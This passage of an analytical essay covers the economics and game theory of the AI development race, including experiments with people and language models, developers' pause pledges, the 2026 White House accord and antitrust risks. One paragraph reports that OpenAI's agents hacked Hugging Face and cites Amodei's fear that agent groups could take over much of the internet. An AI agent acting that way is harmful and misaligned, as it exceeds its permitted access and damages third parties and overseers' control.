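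Han and colleagues include a third strategy, which starts safely and then copies the rival's last move. Adding it doesn't change the boundaries, because a rival that starts unsafely is already ahead by the time the copier responds. When the prize is a long way off, earnings in each round matter more and caution is more common. Developers may then be more careful than serves their own interests, though the public could still want that caution, since the payoffs leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

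Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe work became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had few, but the network made almost no difference when everyone had the same number. They suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the firms with the most rivals. But their simulations had 100 or more developers, so they are weak evidence about a frontier with perhaps ten.

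### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the game on people recruited online. They analysed 338 participants, each playing a company against one other person. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds.

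The company in front won 100 points but could lose all its points in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the company's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a company that won after always choosing unsafe had a 60 percent chance of losing all its points.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, and their appetite for risk in an earlier gambling task did not predict their choices.

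The first result is not that surprising, because a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize against an opponent who always plays safe. In a race of nine rounds, that one round carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Playing it would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made after the first round. The clearest was that participants responded to each other. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just played unsafe than if the opponent had also played safe. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

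The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of that player choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it fell short when the researchers left out the first-round choice. The pattern also seems to reverse for participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, who were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

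The experiment supports the idea that people become more reckless when their rivals do, as both of Fudenberg and Koh's models require. It can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. It also doesn't test whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt everyone, since a setback hurt only the winner. And the participants were playing a short game for small sums, while a developer's board has investors, lawyers and months to decide.

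### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
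| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 typical patterns of play, and human records appeared in all 11. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of these patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5-nano's fell into three cautious ones.

The models were also very easy to steer. Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-loving rather than risk-averse raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to their choices.

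It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. In a separate test of 685 questions, an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the table did not take this test, and the larger ones might do much better.

Pham and colleagues don't offer the results as a forecast of how companies will behave. The experiment is more relevant to a developer that lets AI agents make decisions about its research, because two models with the same instructions could choose very different levels of risk.

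### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or neither?

People who think a slowdown is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race fits that description only when the danger is small.

Let winning be worth $W$, let losing cost $W$, and let losing control of the AI cost both sides $D$. If $q$ is the probability that the winner loses control, building the AI while the other side holds back is worth $(1-q)W - qD$. Holding back together is worth zero, so it is the better choice if

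$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game comes at 10 percent. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 50 percent. A reader of the essay objected that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm of doom, for instance to a leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing. If the benefit were three times the harm, the switch would come at 75 percent.

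Even in an assurance game, a side should hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. With these payoffs, the probability it needs is

$$\frac{(1-q)W}{qD}.$$

When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this is 81 percent at a 12 percent risk of doom and 44 percent at a 20 percent risk. Just past the switch, then, the assurance game is almost as hard to escape as the prisoner's dilemma. This lends some support to an objection the essay quotes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a treaty to be extremely unstable because either side could break out of it quickly, and a few months' lead might be permanent.

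The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, though its author acknowledges in the comments that the game changes if the loser's can too. If each side's AI has an independent probability $q$ of causing doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side does better to hold back when $q$ is above about 11 percent. This is true even if the other side goes ahead, because a second AI would add more danger than it is worth. The race is then neither of the two games, and neither side needs assurance that the other will hold back. So a developer's best choice may depend more on whether its own AI would add to the danger than on how likely doom is.

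*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against a country's own interest. It starts with the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table in the opening section and makes two changes.

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for governments to adapt. It also makes tests for dangerous abilities less useful, since a racing country is unlikely to stop when its model fails one. A race could also lead to war, for example if AI helped one side find the other's nuclear submarines. They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring lasting dominance. The other side could steal the model, sabotage the data centres or stay close enough behind to defend itself.

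These changes weaken the case for racing but don't overturn it. A country now gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back, and it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that races. Any doubt about the rival therefore favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, but that order is enough to make racing the better choice under doubt.

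The best reply to them follows from this. If the rival will race anyway, most of the danger will arise whatever the country does, and holding back only makes the country's own defeat more likely. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. A country can also use deterrence or offer cooperation.

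Under their payoffs, if the rival has a 20 percent chance of holding back when a country races, racing is worth 1.4 on average to that country. Holding back is worth more only if it raises the rival's chance of holding back above 47 percent. A country might manage that with a treaty and inspections, but probably not by setting an example.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between countries. Even if this was true of governments, the argument does not easily apply to the companies of 2026, which were already spending nearly all their margins on staying ahead.

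Executives' statements do not settle which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, said "I think so". Players in a prisoner's dilemma also want everyone to pause, but they differ in that each would break the agreement if the others kept it.

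In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face a prisoner's dilemma over pacing only when they can hide their speed from each other. If each sees the other's speed immediately, both earn more by racing together when the hazard is below the 6 percent cutoff, and pacing together is an equilibrium when it is above. With a hazard of 6.2 percent and a six-month lag in seeing the other's speed, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each would earn even more by racing in secret.

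## Pledges, common rules and antitrust law

Developers that can race in secret need a way to convince each other that they won't. They can make promises, as several did in 2026, or accept a common rule.

### What makes a promise credible

In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each developer earns 3 if both pace, 2 if both race and 4 by racing alone. If A promises to pace whatever happens, B still earns more by racing, and A earns nothing. Real rivals may slow down somewhat in response, as they do in Gan's takeoff model, but in that model restraint by one developer of three achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

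A does better to promise that it will pace only as long as B does. If B believes this, it expects 3 from pacing and 2 from racing, so it paces. The promise can work even if A monitors B imperfectly. If A notices in time with probability $v$ that B is racing, B expects $4(1-v) + 2v$ from racing, which is less than the 3 it expects from pacing whenever $v$ is above one half.

But A also has to keep its word. Once B is pacing, A could earn 4 by racing secretly, and B knows it. A common rule deals with this by adding a penalty $F$. A developer that would gain $G$ by cheating obeys the rule if

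$$vF > G.$$

If a lead earns a developer $1 billion a month, a secret head start of six weeks is worth about $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion to deter the developer. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which the developer would earn from its lead in about 45 minutes.

Outsiders can also learn about a firm from what its promises cost it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $500 million to a developer, through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators. A developer that cares nothing about safety will make any promise that costs it less than that. A promise therefore distinguishes a careful developer from a cynical one only if it costs more than $500 million and outsiders can see that it does, which is difficult when only the firm knows what it would have done otherwise.

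### From June to the White House accord

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

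This is a conditional promise, which should work better than a unilateral one. But nobody could yet verify a pause, so the promise did not yet require anything of Anthropic. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows, and Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to take part. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all four would stop would be only 41 percent.

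On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. OpenAI supported the work in a company statement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It said it believed AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but named no date or threshold. This falls well short of the standard Anthropic set in June, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

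Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

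Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Of the three, that step probably sets back a company acting alone the least, because evaluators don't slow research by much. It is also the step that raises $v$, which makes any later promise more valuable. Amodei expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers more time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which a company slowing down alone could not count on keeping.

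Karpf (2026) noted that week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had responded favourably. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

President Trump and the heads of the five main American developers and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, but does not limit the speed of AI development. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

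Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Audits may raise the chance of catching a developer that breaks its word, but without fines, the only penalties are embarrassment and the threat of a stricter law. That threat may be real, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

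### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not prompted by a safety incident.

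Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days. Both could be right. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late, the company could lose $1.5 billion of profit, at $1 billion a month, while its researchers keep working on smaller experiments. But such a short slowdown does little to reduce risk. In Gan's model, if every developer finished the takeoff three days later, the 75 percent risk of catastrophe would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Better security and alignment in the new model could easily matter more than the few days of delay.

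The delay is a stronger signal than a statement of principle, because Anthropic gave something up. How much it gave up is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors did not seem to expect a large loss. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the same essay proposed new rules for the company's rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety was also a sacrifice.

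The length of Anthropic's voluntary speed limit fits the theory better. A developer should accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The 14 days give a rough idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait when its rivals don't have to.

Amodei also believes that good practices spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. A promise made by one company therefore puts some pressure on its rivals, which may lose staff if they ignore it. He acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz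 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers it a poor bargain, because Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence in exchange for standards that are still far too low.

### Promises with an exit

Developers' safety policies have also allowed them to relax their own safeguards if rivals were less careful. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic reserved a similar right in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk.

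That reasoning holds if the rival's system would cause the disaster anyway. But if each developer's system adds a separate danger, as in Gan's model, a second careless developer makes things considerably worse. Such a clause can also spread carelessness, because one developer that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one grounds to do the same. The clause also does little to deter the first developer, which may be glad to see its rivals lower their standards or may not care.

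OpenAI's charter makes the opposite kind of promise, that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close. The charter gives only an example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Each developer could therefore always decide that no rival qualified.

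Anthropic said in June that it would probably pause if others verifiably did, but the November essay by its chief executive, Amodei, weakens that offer in a similar way. He called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but a conditional offer means less when the person who would have to carry it out thinks the condition can't be met.

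### Why a company might ask for regulation

The race models offer an innocent explanation for these requests. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, for instance, a firm that gains nothing by slowing down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone.

Critics see the proposals as an attempt to gain market power. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to serve itself. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), from the conservative site The Patriot Post, likewise asks who stands to gain most from the proposed rules. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Karpf points out that Anthropic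 was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

A rule can raise a company's profits even while raising its costs. In the earlier pricing formula, the most a leader can charge depends on its rival's marginal cost. If a rule adds $1 per million tokens to the leader's costs and $3 to the rival's, the leader can raise its price by $3 and make $2 more per million tokens. Fixed costs also favour large firms. Audits costing $100 million a year would take about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with annual revenue of $200 million.

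The two explanations predict different positions on exempting small firms from a law. A company that wants only a truce should be happy to exempt them, because it needs to bind only the few rivals that could overtake it, while a company that wants protection from newcomers should resist exemptions. SB 53 already places its main duties only on the largest developers. Even this kind of threshold can help incumbents a little, because a growing firm begins to bear the full cost of the rules just as it becomes a serious competitor.

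How the law slows developers down also matters. A leader looking for protection should prefer a law that limits everyone to the same rate of progress, which keeps it ahead, to a ceiling on capability, which lets followers catch up. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set back Anthropic itself, which relies heavily on its own models for research, but less so if its rivals rely on theirs just as much.

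On two other points, Amodei has asked for less protection than an incumbent might want. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal standard and immunity for everyone who meets it.

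Amodei accepts liability for negligence, which is easier on developers than the strict liability Gabriel Weil favours. He also supports three bills meant to hold back China's AI developers, and these would hurt Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic. His support for them is as consistent with his stated fear of authoritarian states as it is with self-interest.

The evidence so far counts somewhat against the capture explanation, but it comes mostly from Amodei's own writing. Anthropic's lobbying over an actual bill would be more informative. If the company kept supporting the bill after Congress exempted small firms and moved the cost of audits onto the largest developers, it would be hard to believe that its main motive was protection from competition. A company's motives also don't determine whether the rule it proposes would shut out competitors or prevent a disaster.

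### Why an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning regardless of any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because companies that jointly produce less can charge more. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop and sell new products.

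Developers might lose even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

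Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies other developers. Those developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit.

| Arrangement | Effect on the race | Risk under the Sherman Act |
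|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses by its own decision | Weak, since rivals can carry on | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Stronger | Uncertain, because one firm's failed test stops another's work |
| Developers sign a joint agreement to pause | Strong if it includes inspections and penalties | High |
| A law requires developers to pause | Strongest | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

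The first three rows show that inspections, notices and penalties make a promise credible but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in *Buist v. Anthropic*, on behalf of a larger class of customers. According to Stan, the complaint relies on public statements and includes no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

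According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. That may be hard to prove, because four days after they sued, OpenAI and Anthropic continued their price war with cheaper models, which is not how a cartel normally behaves. The plaintiffs must also show that the developers agreed to slow down. If each developer had slowed down only because it saw the others doing so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, there might be no agreement.

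Even a weak antitrust case can worry a company's lawyers, because a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. If a court found that 20 million subscribers had lost $10 each, the companies would owe $600 million, after what might be years of litigation. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal authorities decide not to. Felstead argues that fear of such suits discourages even cooperation that courts would probably allow. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market when they tested each other's models in 2025.

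### Safe harbours

Felstead's two articles set out several ways to protect cooperation on safety. They would not all protect a slowdown.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, provided that they are public, temporary and open to review. A second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would let developers warn each other about a dangerous ability, but it would not let them agree to stop work because of it.

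The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into the subject. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Either step would make federal enforcement less likely, but neither would have prevented *Buist*, because private plaintiffs don't need the government's permission to sue.

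A law that required developers to stop at specified danger levels would remove most of the problem. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Felstead, writing in June, considered such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Others oppose any exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for one "a ruse". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because developers that share their training schedules could also learn when to hold their prices. Felstead too wants a narrow exemption, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion.

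### Whether customers would lose

Suppose a better model would be worth an extra $10 a month to a subscriber, and developers jointly delay it by six months. The subscriber loses $60. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the subscriber's chance of dying by more than 6 in a million. In Gan's model, a common rule that allows a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, so even a reduction thousands of times smaller would justify the delay.

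The delay might also postpone medical advances. If the subscriber has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and the better model would reduce that chance by just a hundredth, six months without it raises the chance of dying by 50 in a million. The slowdown would then have to lower the risk by more than 56 in a million. That is still far below Gan's figure, but a short pause that developers don't use for safety work might not lower the risk that much.

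If a pause at the frontier lets other developers catch up, competition will push prices down, which may offset part of what subscribers lose by waiting. If developers instead agree to move at the same rate, the leader keeps its advantage and can keep charging a premium for it.
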